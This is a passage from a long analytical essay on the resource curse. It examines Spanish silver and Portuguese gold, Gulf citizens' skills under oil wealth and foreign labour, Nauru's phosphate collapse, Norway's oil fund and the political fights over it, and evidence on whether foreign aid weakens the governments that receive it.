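Several other things went wrong in Spain at about the same time, and silver may have caused some of them. Santander, for example, shipped 17,000 sacks of wool a year in the early 1570s but only 605 by 1622. Charotti and colleagues attribute this decline to Dutch disease. Local prices did rise as that theory predicts. Charotti, Pereira Dos Santos and Palma (2023), in slides with the same title as the paper, cite an increase of 10% to 14% in the price of non-traded goods between 1550 and about 1580.

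That looks too small to destroy nearly all of a trade in which Castile had a strong natural advantage. War is at least as plausible a cause. Cloth makers in the Low Countries were major customers for Castilian wool, and exports began to fall after 1570, while Spain was fighting a revolt there. If silver paid for that war, it still contributed to the damage, but through the king's choices rather than through wages and prices. Drelichman and Voth also point out that Dutch disease should reverse once the windfall ends, so it cannot explain centuries of decline on its own.

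Castile's population shrank markedly in the early seventeenth century, and the city of Burgos fell from 20,000 people in 1575 to 3,000 in 1646. Depopulation makes an economy smaller, but in a farming society it also leaves more land for each person, so it does not easily explain why income per head fell behind.

Better local data would help to separate these causes. In *Treasure, competitiveness, and institutions*, Bonfatti, Brzezinski and colleagues (2021) proposed collecting city-level prices from Andalusia, where the silver landed, and from two regions less exposed to it. They expected Andalusia to show the most damage, and noted that earlier researchers had lacked the data to test this.

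Some economists think Spain's problems were older than the silver. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued in 2005 that Spain's medieval institutions were already more absolutist than those of England or the Netherlands, so Spanish merchants could not turn profits from Atlantic trade into political power. Henriques and Palma tested this by comparing how often parliaments met, how often rulers debased the coinage or raised extraordinary taxes, and the interest rulers paid on their debts. Abad and Palma report that the comparison gave no evidence that Spain or Portugal had worse institutions than England before the English Civil War of the 1640s. The Cortes of Castile met about as often as the English parliament until the second half of the seventeenth century.

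If Henriques and Palma are right, Spain's institutions fell behind England's only after a century of silver, which is consistent with silver being the cause. It would also mean that fairly good institutions did not protect Spain as they are often said to have protected Botswana. But how often a parliament met is an imperfect measure of its power. Kings called the Cortes when they needed money, and the Spanish Crown needed it often because it kept defaulting. In the 1570s the Cortes met, objected at length and then granted most of the money Philip wanted.

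### Portugal's gold

Portugal offers a second test. It had colonies and overseas trade from around 1500 but little precious metal until the 1690s, when prospectors found large amounts of gold in Brazil. Enslaved Africans mined much of it. Income per head grew until the 1750s, stagnated and then fell. In 1750 Portugal was still well off by western European standards, but a century later it was the region's poorest country. Again using synthetic control, Kedrosky and Palma (2025) estimate in *The Cross of Gold* that by 1800 Portugal's income per head was 40% lower than it would have been without the gold.

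This partly answers Campos's point about colonies and crops. Portugal had had an empire for about two centuries when the gold arrived, and its economy had done reasonably well, so an empire alone does not seem to ruin a country. The prices of Portugal's nontradable goods also rose by more than 30% relative to tradable ones, a much larger shift than in Spain.

The Portuguese estimate has its own problems. An earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, about when growth stopped. Charotti and colleagues ended their comparison in 1750 to exclude England's Industrial Revolution and the wars that followed the French Revolution, but Kedrosky and Palma's comparison runs to 1800 and includes the beginning of both. The two studies also share a method and an author, so a flaw in the approach could affect both results.

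## What happens to citizens' skills when oil pays and foreigners do the work?

Ross found little sign that separating income from work explains why oil states are autocratic, but that separation could still affect what people learn to do. The Gulf monarchies are a good test because oil pays for much of what their citizens have and foreigners do most of the work. The labour market there probably gives citizens few reasons to acquire practical skills in the first place. The common claim that oil has made them lose their skills is hard to support. Governments have had some success in changing these incentives, but with serious drawbacks.

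### Ministries for citizens, sponsors for foreigners

Gulf governments share oil income with their citizens largely by employing them. In June 2026, 83% of Kuwaiti workers had government jobs, according to official figures in El Balad's *المصريون في المركز الثاني.. العمالة الهندية تتصدر سوق العمل في الكويت*. Private employers mostly recruit abroad, under a sponsorship system called kafala that ties a foreigner's right to stay to one employer. Gulf states classify these foreigners as temporary workers, according to Migration Information Source. Sponsored workers can't easily move to a competitor, so employers have little reason to raise their pay.

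The average Kuwaiti worker earns 1,603 dinars a month (about $5,200) and the average foreigner 356 (about $1,150). These averages cover different jobs, and more than half of Kuwaiti workers have degrees, against 14.6% of foreign workers, according to The Siasat Daily's *Indians remain Kuwait's largest expat workforce in 2025*. But a citizen who can earn 1,500 dinars at a ministry will not work as a cashier for 400, and a shopkeeper can't pay much more while competing shops hire foreigners.

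Foreign labour also weakens Dutch disease. The shirt factory in the earlier example closed because the oil boom raised wages across the country, but a Gulf factory can bring in more workers at the old wage. The IMF (2015) credited foreign labour with supporting rapid growth outside the oil sector and keeping inflation low, but warned about weak productivity growth and the small number of citizens in private jobs. So these countries kept businesses that an oil boom might otherwise have closed, but foreigners gained most of the work experience.

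The population figures below come from De Bel-Air (2026), *A Gulf Crisis Is Also a Migrant Crisis*. The employment figures come from *GCC*, a table that GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration, compiled from national statistics.

| Country | Citizens, share of population | Foreigners, share of population | Foreigners, share of private employment (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 32.1% (2024) | 67.9% (2024) | 95.8% |
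| Qatar | about 12% (2022 estimate) | 87.9% (2022 estimate) | 99.4% (of the private labour force) |
| UAE | about 13% (2022 estimate) | 87.1% (2022 estimate) | not published |
| Saudi Arabia | 55.6% (2024) | 44.4% (2024) | 79.7% |

Private business can do well under these conditions. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019) argue in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* that the richest Gulf states have avoided many aspects of the resource curse. In their account, rulers with a lot of oil money per citizen can safely let business owners grow rich, because comfortable people have little reason to fund a rebellion. Rulers with less oil per person, as in Algeria or Iraq, have more to fear from business owners. The evidence is descriptive and mostly concerns how secure owners' property is. Whether citizens learn anything from a business depends on whom it hires.

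### Has Kuwait deskilled its citizens?

Kuwaitis get free health care and education, subsidised housing, child benefits and, in most cases, a government job. In Fair Observer's *FO Talks*, the author Bryn Barnard values these benefits at $33,000 to $60,000 a year per citizen, "depending on how you do your counting".

The upper figure looks too high. Kuwait planned to spend 24.5 billion dinars in the 2025–26 fiscal year, according to Saeed in *Lower oil income widens Kuwait's 2025-2026 fiscal gap*. That is about $79 billion, or roughly $51,000 for each of about 1.56 million citizens, and it also covers the army, the roads and everything the state does for foreigners. Benefits could reach $60,000 only if we count items outside the budget, such as the income the state gives up by selling fuel cheaply at home. The lower figure is more believable, at about two-thirds of the budget. Even that presumably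 includes government salaries, which shouldn't be counted entirely as gifts because employees such as nurses do useful work in return.

Barnard also says that "Kuwaitis have been deskilled", because most of them work in protected jobs where promotion has little to do with performance, but he offers no data for this. He says Kuwait brought in foreign teachers, engineers and administrators because it lacked the skills to build a modern state, so Kuwaitis didn't have those skills to lose. Kuwaitis did once have a reputation as pearl divers and seafarers, but the pearl trade collapsed around 1930, when Japanese growers began selling cultured pearls, well before Kuwait first exported oil in 1946.

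Test scores also fail to show a decline. In TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, Kuwait's fourth-graders scored 342 in mathematics in 2011, 353 in 2015 and 383 in 2019. The scale has a midpoint of 500, so these are very poor results for such a rich country, and the 2019 score only equalled that of Morocco, which is far poorer. But they were improving. (The scores include foreign children at school in Kuwait, so they are a rough guide to citizens.)

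Many Kuwaitis have degrees, but their school system is weak, which is roughly what one would expect if the certificate matters more than the knowledge. A student who expects a ministry to hire her needs to graduate, but she has less reason to learn skills that a private employer would value.

Productivity figures can't settle what happens to citizens' skills. The weak productivity growth that worried the IMF describes whole economies in which most workers are foreign. Employers with access to cheap labour have little reason to buy machines, so output per worker could stagnate even if every citizen were highly skilled.

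### What Saudi hiring quotas achieved

In 2011 Saudi Arabia introduced Nitaqat ("bands") to push citizens into private firms. The programme set minimum shares of Saudi staff for those with ten or more workers. The labour ministry sorted firms into colour bands, restricted visas for those below their quota and made it easier for those above it to recruit abroad.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, five of them Saudi, and must meet a 10% quota for Saudis. It can hire six more Saudis, which gives it 11 out of 106, or dismiss 50 foreigners, which leaves five out of 50. Hiring is usually much less disruptive, even if the six new workers are expensive and have little to do.

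Peck (2017), in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?*, used government records covering all Saudi private firms to compare those just below their quotas for Saudi workers with those just above. Most firms that complied did so by hiring Saudis. She estimates that over 16 months the programme added 63,000 Saudi jobs at existing firms. It also caused 11,000 firms to close, raising the share that shut down from 19% to 28%, and left total private employment 948,000 lower than it would otherwise have been. That is about 15 fewer jobs overall for every Saudi job gained, though foreigners would have held nearly all of the lost jobs.

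The 63,000 figure depends a good deal on which firms are compared. When Peck compared firms below the quota with all those in the next band up, she got 258,000. But some firms with more Saudis than they needed seem to have lost them to firms that had too few. These workers had only changed employers, so she prefers the lower estimate.

The costs fell mainly on firms that had never employed a Saudi, which made up 74% of the total. Peck found no significant rise in closures among firms that had at least one Saudi employee at the start. She suggests that hiring a first Saudi has large fixed costs, such as finding candidates and, under the law at the time, building separate workspaces and entrances for women. If so, later hires should be cheaper. However, a survey she cites found managers worried that firms were hiring Saudis only to fill the quota, in which case those employees weren't learning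 a trade.

The number of Saudis in private jobs grew by around 40%, from about 1.7 million in 2015 to 2.4 million in 2024, according to GLMM's figures. But the foreign share of private employment only fell from 83.0% to 79.7%, because firms also hired about a million more foreigners. The official series changed source during this period, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. In Kuwait the foreign share rose slightly, from 95.3% to 95.8%.

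### Women, schools and Vision 2030

Saudi women have made larger gains. Fewer than 20% were working or looking for work in 2017. By late 2024 the official figure was about 36%, above the 30% target in Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the country less dependent on oil. Quotas contributed early on. Firms with binding quotas were slow to hire women at first, then took on growing numbers every month, according to a commentary from KFCRIS, a Saudi research centre. The government later let women drive and relaxed many of the rules that kept them out of workplaces. The country had plenty of oil money before and after these changes, so oil income alone can't have kept women at home.

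Vision 2030 has also relied on huge state-funded projects, which mostly created work for foreign builders. By mid-2026 the government was scaling back some of its ambitions. The National's *IMF says prolonged Iran war could weigh on Saudi Arabia's medium-term outlook* (2026) reports that the sovereign wealth fund had shifted towards domestic investment, and that Neom, a planned $500 billion city, was to become a logistics hub.

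The UAE has its own quota programme, Emiratisation. Since 2022, private firms with at least 50 employees have had to raise the Emirati share of their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, with a target of 10% by the end of 2026. Firms that fall short pay fines. The state also tops up the wages of Emiratis who take private-sector jobs. The labour ministry counted more than 150,000 Emiratis in such jobs by mid-2025. It has also fined firms for hiring Emiratis in name only, so the count probably measures compliance better than it measures skill.

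UAE rulers have also tried to change what young people want by reforming some state schools to produce more enterprising citizens. In *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017), the political scientist Calvert Jones compared pupils in the reformed schools with pupils in ordinary ones. She found that the reforms had produced "entitled patriots", who were prouder of their country but also felt more entitled to a government job. Some of that difference may have existed before they enrolled. Still, it isn't surprising that lessons in enterprise had little effect on children who could see that their parents' government jobs paid better.

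### Perhaps citizens are choosing sensibly

One reply is that Gulf citizens have made a good choice. A Kuwaiti who turns down a low-paid private job for a secure one with short hours is doing what most people would do in her place, and economists don't usually see a rich person's early retirement as a problem. The IMF credits the Gulf model with large improvements in living standards over several decades, and a family that no longer worries about hospital bills is better off.

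This seems right about individuals, but policy sets the options they choose between. A government job pays a citizen only if she turns up, so it doesn't give her free time. *A curse on leisure?*, a 2024 paper in *Energy Economics*, argues that resource wealth ought to allow people more leisure as well as more income, but finds the opposite in recent cross-country data. It suggests that governments may favour employment over leisure, and recommends sharing out the money directly. A Kuwaiti who got the same income without the job might rest or open a workshop, both of which the present arrangement discourages.

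People who had no part in the choice also do much of the work that makes these comfortable lives possible. Barnard describes employers who hold workers' passports and control their movements, and agrees that the system resembles bonded labour. A full account of the welfare gains would have to include these workers.

The security is also less certain than it looks. Kuwait has withdrawn citizenship from thousands of people in recent years, and Barnard thinks one purpose is to reduce the number of people entitled to benefits. The emir suspended parliament in 2024, so Kuwaitis have few ways to object.

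### When the money stops

Living on oil money makes sense only while the money lasts, and in 2026 much of it stopped for a while. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, Kuwait's route to the world oil market. Kuwait's oil sector was still largely paralysed in August, according to Arab News' *'Biggest crisis for oil sector'* (2026). The government had planned a deficit of 6.3 billion dinars for the fiscal year to 31 March, which ended about a month after the war began. The actual deficit was 7.1 billion dinars ($23 billion).

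In October the IMF projected that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7% in 2026 and Qatar's by 15.6%, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the UAE did better because they could export by other routes, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia withstand regional conflict shock, says IMF* (2026), though the IMF expects Gulf output to remain below its pre-war path even in 2030. But by November the National Bank of Kuwait found several indicators back at or near their pre-war levels, according to Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع* (2026).

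Most foreign workers stayed during the war, so it did not show whether citizens could take over their jobs. Saudi Arabia lost only 16,000 foreign workers, not counting domestic staff, in the three months to June (Martin, 2026, *Saudi's expat workforce shrinks for the first time in more than two*). In Kuwait, the number of foreign workers outside private homes was 2.9% higher in June than a year earlier, while the number of Kuwaitis in work was 3.9% lower.

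Migrants often stayed because they had nowhere better to go. NDTV's *Trying To Survive* describes migrants in Dubai who had lost jobs or taken pay cuts and were going door to door for work. MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) reports a sharp fall in departures from the main sending countries, so fewer new workers were arriving too. De Bel-Air (2026), in *Conflict, Demographic Change, and Labor Restructuring in the GCC*, had predicted in March that the war would change which migrants the Gulf employed without ending its reliance on them. She pointed out that after the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, employers in several Gulf states increasingly replaced Arab workers with South Asians rather than with citizens.

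Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, grew rich from mining and then lost that income for good. The island consisted largely of high-grade phosphate, which foreign companies had mined for fertiliser since 1907. Nauru became independent in 1968 and took over the mines two years later. By the mid-1970s, its people had one of the highest average incomes in the world. They paid no income tax, and workers from other Pacific islands and from China did much of the digging.

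Nauru's government knew that the phosphate would run out and put part of the income into trust funds, which were worth more than A$1 billion at their peak. It then lost most of the money through bad investments, corruption and heavy borrowing. One of the investments was a musical about Leonardo da Vinci that flopped in London in 1993. By the early 2000s the best phosphate was gone, mining had stripped about 80% of the land, and creditors were seizing the country's property abroad. Since 2001 Nauru has relied on a new rent, earning much of its income by holding asylum seekers for Australia.

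Nauru is weak evidence about skills. An island that small, with most of its soil gone, would have had trouble building other industries however well trained its people were. The loss of its savings contributed at least as much to its collapse. If the government had managed them well, they could have supported the small population for a very long time.

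## Did Norway make its oil wealth a collective choice?

Nauru and Norway both tried to save their resource income, but only Norway still has the money. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth $2.3 trillion, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, or about $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Norwegians also learned to produce the oil themselves, and they decided what to do with the income through parliament and mostly in public. It is less clear whether another country could copy them, because Norway already had most of what it needed before anyone found oil.

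### A working state before the oil

By the late 1960s Norway was already one of the world's richest countries per person. Thomassen (2025) notes in *The Iraqi Connection* that the country also had varied industries, a well-educated population and long-established democratic institutions. Governments had answered to parliament since 1884. Taxes took roughly a third of national income, and unions and employers had bargained nationally since the 1930s.

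Norwegian officials also had some experience dealing with foreign companies that wanted the country's resources. In the early twentieth century, foreign investors came to buy waterfalls for hydropower. Parliament let them build power stations on the condition that they hand the stations over to the state free of charge after several decades.

### Taking control of the oil

Norway's first oil policy was cautious. In 1965 it let multinational companies explore large parts of its seabed, under rules that officials had worked out with the companies. In late 1969 the American firm Phillips Petroleum discovered the huge Ekofisk field. The Labour Party accused the centre-right government of losing control of the oil, and took office in early 1971. The country was also debating whether to join the European Community, which made self-determination popular, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum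 (2017).

In June 1971 a parliamentary committee summed up its oil policy in ten points, later known as the "ten oil commandments". Its chairman, Rolf Hellem, was a railway worker who had read almost everything he could find about oil. Gjerde's *The 10 oil commandments* lists all ten. The committee called first for national supervision and control of all operations, and in other points for new industries based on oil, a ban on routinely burning off usable gas, and a state oil company. Parliament passed the programme unanimously.

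The parties agreed less about what the state company, Statoil, should do. An expert committee wanted it only to hold shares in ventures that other firms ran. Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist at the Ministry of Industry, argued for an operational company, which could employ its own engineers and drill its own wells. He had worked for the foreign-owned company that produced Iraq's oil, and had seen that its power came from the people who knew the geology and the equipment. Iraq could nationalise the wells, but most of the people with that knowledge were British or American. In spring 1972 he and a colleague spent a week in an isolated cabin drafting the proposal, which parliament accepted.

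Magazine articles such as Pacific Standard's *How Farouk al Kasim Saved Norway From Its Oil* give al-Kasim much of the credit for what followed. Thomassen rejects that story. Labour politicians had been asking for an active state company since 1970, and the minister might well have chosen one whatever al-Kasim advised. Still, most of al-Kasim's colleagues in the oil office opposed such a company, and civil servants had a lot of influence in those hurried years, so without him the minister could have decided against it.

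Another Iraqi, Hasan Zakariya, had helped write the 1968 resolution in which OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, told its members to seek control of their own oil. He lectured Norwegian officials on participation agreements, under which a state company becomes a partner in each oil venture. In his 1972 report to the ministry, he wrote that a 50% state share was the most common arrangement. From 1973 Norway required a 50% share for Statoil in every new concession. Norwegians therefore took a good part of their design from poorer countries, on terms they set themselves. Several Middle Eastern states had used the design first, so it can't explain Norway's success on its own.

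Partnership gave Norwegians access to skills as well as profits. The American company Mobil ran the giant Statfjord field at first, with Statoil as the largest owner. Statoil's staff worked alongside Mobil's, and Statoil took over running the field in 1987. From the late 1970s, when awarding new concessions, the government also favoured foreign companies that did research in Norway. This access to skills is the main contrast with Kuwait, where the state came to own the oil company but foreigners still do most of the country's work. Norway already had shipyards and engineering schools, though, so its people were well placed to learn.

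### How the fund works

Norway took control of its oil long before it began saving the income. Its governments borrowed heavily abroad in the 1970s, expecting oil income to cover the debt, and after the oil price collapsed in 1986 the country went through a recession and a banking crisis. Parliament passed the law creating the fund in 1990. The law puts the state's net oil income into the fund and allows money out only when parliament votes to transfer it to the budget. The state had no surplus to save for several years, so it made the first deposit, of just under 2 billion kroner, in 1996.

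The fund invests only abroad, which limits Dutch disease, because buying American shares doesn't push up the krone or Norwegian wages.

In 2001 parliament backed a rule that, over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation), so that the fund keeps its value. The estimated return was initially 4% a year, but the government cut it to 3% starting with the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The ministry applies the rule to the budget deficit excluding oil income, adjusted for the business cycle, so a recession that reduces tax receipts does not by itself force the government to cut services.

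For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That implies a fund of about 22,500 billion kroner. At that value, the rule works out as follows:

| Share of the fund | Spending per year (billion kroner) |
|---|---|
| 4% (the original estimate) | about 900 |
| 3% (the estimate since 2018) | about 675 |
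| 2.7% (the 2027 proposal) | 608 |

The government stays below 3% because it expects to need more in bad years. If share prices fell and the fund lost 30% of its value, it would be worth about 15,800 billion kroner, and 3% of that is 473 billion. Spending of 608 billion would then be almost 3.9% of the fund. The rule lets the government close the gap over several years, but closing it would still take spending cuts, higher taxes or a market recovery worth about 135 billion kroner a year.

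The fund was due to pay for 26.8% of budget spending in 2026, up from 21.5% in 2024. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance warns that this leaves the budget more exposed to a long fall in the markets. Taxes from the rest of the economy still cover more than 70%, so Norwegians fund their own government in a way that most Gulf citizens do not.

### Who decides

A country can save its oil money well without its people having much say. Abu Dhabi has saved a great deal, but its ruling family decides how to use the money and publishes far less about it than Norway does. Norway's parliament approves the rule for spending from the country's oil fund and votes on each year's withdrawal, and anyone can look up which companies the fund owns shares in.

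Labour governs without a majority, so it had to negotiate the 2027 budget, for example, with four other parties in the centre and on the left (Solsvik and Wagner, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*, 2026). The deal announced in November added 7.4 billion kroner of oil money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). It included more money for hospitals, cheaper diesel, and a monthly public transport pass for 499 kroner in every county. A Norwegian government has to bargain before it spends, unlike Castile's kings, who spent their silver before they went to the Cortes.

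Each party to the same deal got something for its voters and the fund paid the difference, so one could read it less kindly. But the deal added only about 1% to the planned withdrawal, and total spending stayed near 2.7% of the fund. Norway also spends the money through its budget, where each use is weighed against other public needs, whereas Alaska pays part of its oil income to residents as a yearly dividend.

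### The fight over the ethics rules

Norwegians also argue about which companies the fund should own. Since 2004 it has followed ethical guidelines set by parliament. The guidelines rule out, for example, makers of nuclear weapons and companies that contribute to serious abuses in war. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised the central bank's board, which usually agreed. The council then published its reasons.

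The fund's Israeli investments became an issue in the 2025 election campaign. That August the fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American firm whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish buildings in Gaza. The Trump administration protested, and leading Republicans called for tariffs on Norway and visa restrictions on the fund's managers. According to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian business site, the existing rules might also have forced the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft and Amazon because of their links to Israel's war in Gaza.

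On 4 November 2025 parliament suspended the council's recommendations while a commission reviewed the guidelines. Labour won the vote with support from the right, against most of its usual allies. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left, accused finance minister Jens Stoltenberg of undermining guidelines he had helped to write, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine*. Her party then tried to use the 2026 budget talks to make the fund divest from Israel entirely, but failed, according to The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025). However, The Jerusalem Post reports that a separate budget agreement between Labour and two other parties included a clause about the fund and the Genocide Convention.

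In its October 2026 report, the commission proposed letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stoltenberg had argued that Norway already buys fighter jets and frigates from some of the companies it refuses to own. The commission also wanted to end the council's right to recommend exclusions. The council's head, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if that happened, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He argued that the old system had kept politics out of decisions about individual companies. The government plans to present its own proposals in spring 2027, and HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reports that the commission's nuclear weapons proposal would have enough votes in parliament.

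Losing a vote doesn't show that accountability has failed, and the losing side can campaign to reverse the result. American pressure is more worrying. More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, so Norway has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The government denies that this was the reason for the suspension, but Ingrid Fiskaa, a Socialist Left MP, says fear of Trump's reaction was "without doubt" a motive. Nobody outside the government can settle that, but the timing makes her suspicion reasonable. The fund seems to have made Norway more cautious in dealing with other countries, even though it gives the country more freedom at home.

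Some campaigners also fear that the reasons for excluding companies will no longer be public. That would reduce accountability whichever companies the fund owns.

### Has Norway become too rich?

Martin Bech Holte, an economist who used to run McKinsey's Norwegian office, thinks oil money has made Norway complacent. His 2025 bestseller, *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), argues that the oil fund lets politicians put off hard choices. In his view, the state wastes money on projects with poor returns, and generous benefits weaken people's reasons to work.

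Some of the data support him. A government commission found in 2015 that productivity outside the oil industry had grown by about 3% a year in the decade to 2005, but by less than 1% a year after that. Norwegian employees miss around 7% of working days through illness, one of the highest rates in the rich world. Spending from the fund rose from 10.2% of the non-oil economy's normal output in 2024 to 12.6% in 2026, according to the ministry's figures and *The Revised National Budget*, published by the Norwegian government.

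Economists mainly reply that productivity growth slowed in most rich countries at about the same time, including many without oil. Sick leave also fits Holte's story poorly. Norwegians have had full sick pay since 1978, long before the fund existed. By 2001, when the fund was still small, absence was already high enough for the government, unions and employers to sign an agreement to cut it by a fifth. Absence is also higher because Norway employs many people who might have left work for health reasons in other countries. The government expects unemployment of only 2.1% in 2027, so there is little sign that Norwegians have given up working.

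Holte's argument about public spending is stronger. The rule limits the share of the fund that a government can spend, but not the amount. The fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, so the same percentage now provides more than twice as much money, before inflation. Most of the fund's recent growth came from investment returns, so a good decade on foreign stock markets gives Norwegian politicians more to spend without anyone in Norway having done much to earn it. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance suggests studying other ways to apply the rule when the fund's value changes a lot. I would expect so much extra money to affect how carefully governments choose projects, but I know of no estimate that separates that effect from ordinary waste.

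### Good institutions or good luck?

Thomassen cites a 2015 study's joke that the only way to repeat Norway's success was "to start with 4.5 million Norwegians". Chirkova (2017), in *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies*, finds that almost all recent studies describe the resource curse as a threat to countries with weak institutions. Her list of successes includes Australia, Canada, Chile, Malaysia and Botswana as well as Norway.

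But people tend to draw up such lists after they know the results. Chirkova notes that some early studies counted Venezuela as a success too. It became a democracy in 1958 and took in exiles from dictatorships elsewhere in Latin America. Its income per person peaked in 1977, and its democracy later decayed. A researcher writing in 1975 might have concluded that Venezuela's institutions had protected it.

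Norway was lucky in several ways. It found oil just before prices quadrupled in 1973, and OPEC members were already showing how to take control from the oil companies. The oil was under the sea, so nobody had to be moved off their land. Norway also had a great deal of oil for its small population.

Britain found oil in the same sea as Norway at about the same time, and had equally old democratic institutions. It remained a democracy but spent the income as it came in and never built a comparable fund. Saving would have been harder for Britain because it had far less oil per person, but the comparison still suggests that good institutions can protect a country from the worst political effects of oil without making it save. Norway took about twenty years to set up its fund, after a good deal of overspending. Its institutions helped most by letting Norwegians notice the mistake and agree on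 a remedy while there was still plenty of oil to sell.

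## Does long-term aid weaken the states that receive it?

Norwegians could spend decades arguing about their oil money because no foreign government could cut it off. Governments that depend on foreign aid lack that security, and some economists argue that aid also makes them worse at governing. The evidence for such a general effect is weak, but there is a better case that aid weakens ministries when it arrives through many separate projects. The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 also showed how many clinics depended on decisions in Washington, though that doesn't settle whether aid had weakened their governments.

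### The case against aid

Peter Bauer, an economist at the London School of Economics, was attacking aid by the early 1970s. He argued that because aid goes to governments, it increases rulers' power over everyone else and makes control of the state more worth fighting for. He also thought that a country with the right conditions for growth could raise money without aid, while a country without them would waste any aid it received.

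Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian economist, argued in *Dead Aid* (2009) that decades of aid to African governments had fed corruption and left leaders with little need to raise taxes. She proposed ending this aid after five years' notice, except for emergency relief. Angus Deaton, a Nobel laureate in economics, based his argument in *The Great Escape* (2013) on the fiscal contract, saying that officials who get most of their budget from donors learn to please donors instead of citizens. He worried most about African countries where aid paid for much of the state's work, but he accepted that health aid had saved many lives.

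One version of this argument depends on citizens watching aid money less closely than their own taxes. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda showed no such difference, so any damage probably comes from how rulers and officials behave.

### How aid differs from oil

A government can spend oil revenue on whatever it likes, but donors choose who gets aid and usually what it pays for, and they send people to check how it is spent. Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, note that governments therefore have less freedom with aid than with their own revenue. Some governments can still get around the restrictions. If a government was going to spend 50 on clinics and a donor gives it 50 for clinics, it can move its own 50 to the army. Jones and Tarp think some of this happens, but not enough to make aid equivalent to oil money.

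Donors can also make aid conditional on fair elections, which gives a ruler who relies on it for a large part of the budget a financial reason to hold them. But the threat to withdraw aid has to be credible, and during the Cold War it often wasn't. The United States supported Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire for decades because he was an ally, regardless of how he treated Zairians. Jones and Tarp also cite evidence that governments close to a donor get more aid when they face a competitive election, which helps them stay in power. Aid could therefore push a government toward fair elections or away from them.

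### Aid and growth

In *Aid and Growth*, Rajan and Subramanian (2005) found little robust evidence that aid either raised or lowered growth. Because donors favour countries that are already in trouble, the study predicted each country's aid from things like colonial ties and population, which shouldn't depend on its recent growth. Aid worked no better in countries with good policies, and no type of aid worked better than the others. These results are disappointing for donors, but they don't support the claim that aid ruins economies.

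Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, found a larger benefit by studying countries that outgrew a World Bank income limit. Since 1987, countries have qualified for the Bank's cheapest loans partly by having an average income below a set threshold. Thirty-five countries rose above the threshold between 1987 and 2010. Other donors tended to cut back along with the Bank after a country crossed, and aid as a share of national income fell by about 59% on average. Galiani and colleagues estimate that raising aid by one percentage point of national income increases annual economic growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points.

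Suppose a country receives aid worth 5% of its income when it crosses the threshold. If aid then falls by 59%, to about 2% of income, the country grows about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than it would have without the cut. In a blog post, Galiani and colleagues identified investment in physical infrastructure as a key reason for the effect.

Countries often cross a threshold like this after unusually good years, and growth tends to slow after such years even without a loss of aid. Unless the estimate fully adjusts for that slowdown, it will overstate the harm from losing aid. The 35 countries were also doing well enough to outgrow the cheapest loans. The estimate does not cover the countries critics worry about most, which have relied on aid for decades without getting near the threshold.

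### Aid and political institutions

The best-known evidence for political damage comes from *The Curse of Aid*, a study of 108 recipient countries between 1960 and 1999 by Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol. It concludes that "aid is a bigger curse than oil". The study estimates that five years of aid at the 75th percentile, meaning more than three-quarters of the sample received, lowers a country's democracy score by between 0.5 and almost 1 point out of 10. The study's working-paper abstract puts the loss from oil revenue at the 75th percentile at only 0.02 points.

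That comparison is probably misleading. Most poor countries have little or no oil, so a country at the 75th percentile for oil revenue may earn little from oil, while one at the 75th percentile for aid receives a lot.

Jones and Tarp reached a different conclusion with data on 104 countries from 1983 to 2010. They scored each country's political institutions by averaging five indicators, and expressed changes in standard deviations, which measure how widely countries' scores are spread. Extra aid worth 1% of national income raised a country's score in the next four-year period by around 2% of a standard deviation. In one of their main models, the increase is 1.7%, and 78% of a country's score carries over from each period to the next. A permanent aid increase of that size therefore adds 1.7%, then another 1.3%, then 1.0%, and the total eventually approaches 8% of a standard deviation.

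Aid for governance, such as support for courts and elections, had a much larger effect, especially when it was stable. Estimates for economic aid were often negative, though most were too imprecise to rely on. Oil and gas exporters scored 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations lower than otherwise similar countries, so in these data oil appears more harmful than aid.

Governance aid may seem more effective than it is because donors are more likely to fund an election commission where the ruler already permits real elections. Some of the improvement might have happened without the aid. Jones and Tarp reduce this problem by comparing a country's institutions with the aid it received in the previous four-year period, but political reforms can take longer than that. They also tried to predict aid from factors such as colonial history, but report that these were weak predictors.

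The two studies cover different periods, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Djankov and colleagues mostly covered the Cold War years, when donors paid allies regardless of how they governed. In 2004, Thad Dunning found that aid to Africa was associated with more democracy only from the late 1980s.

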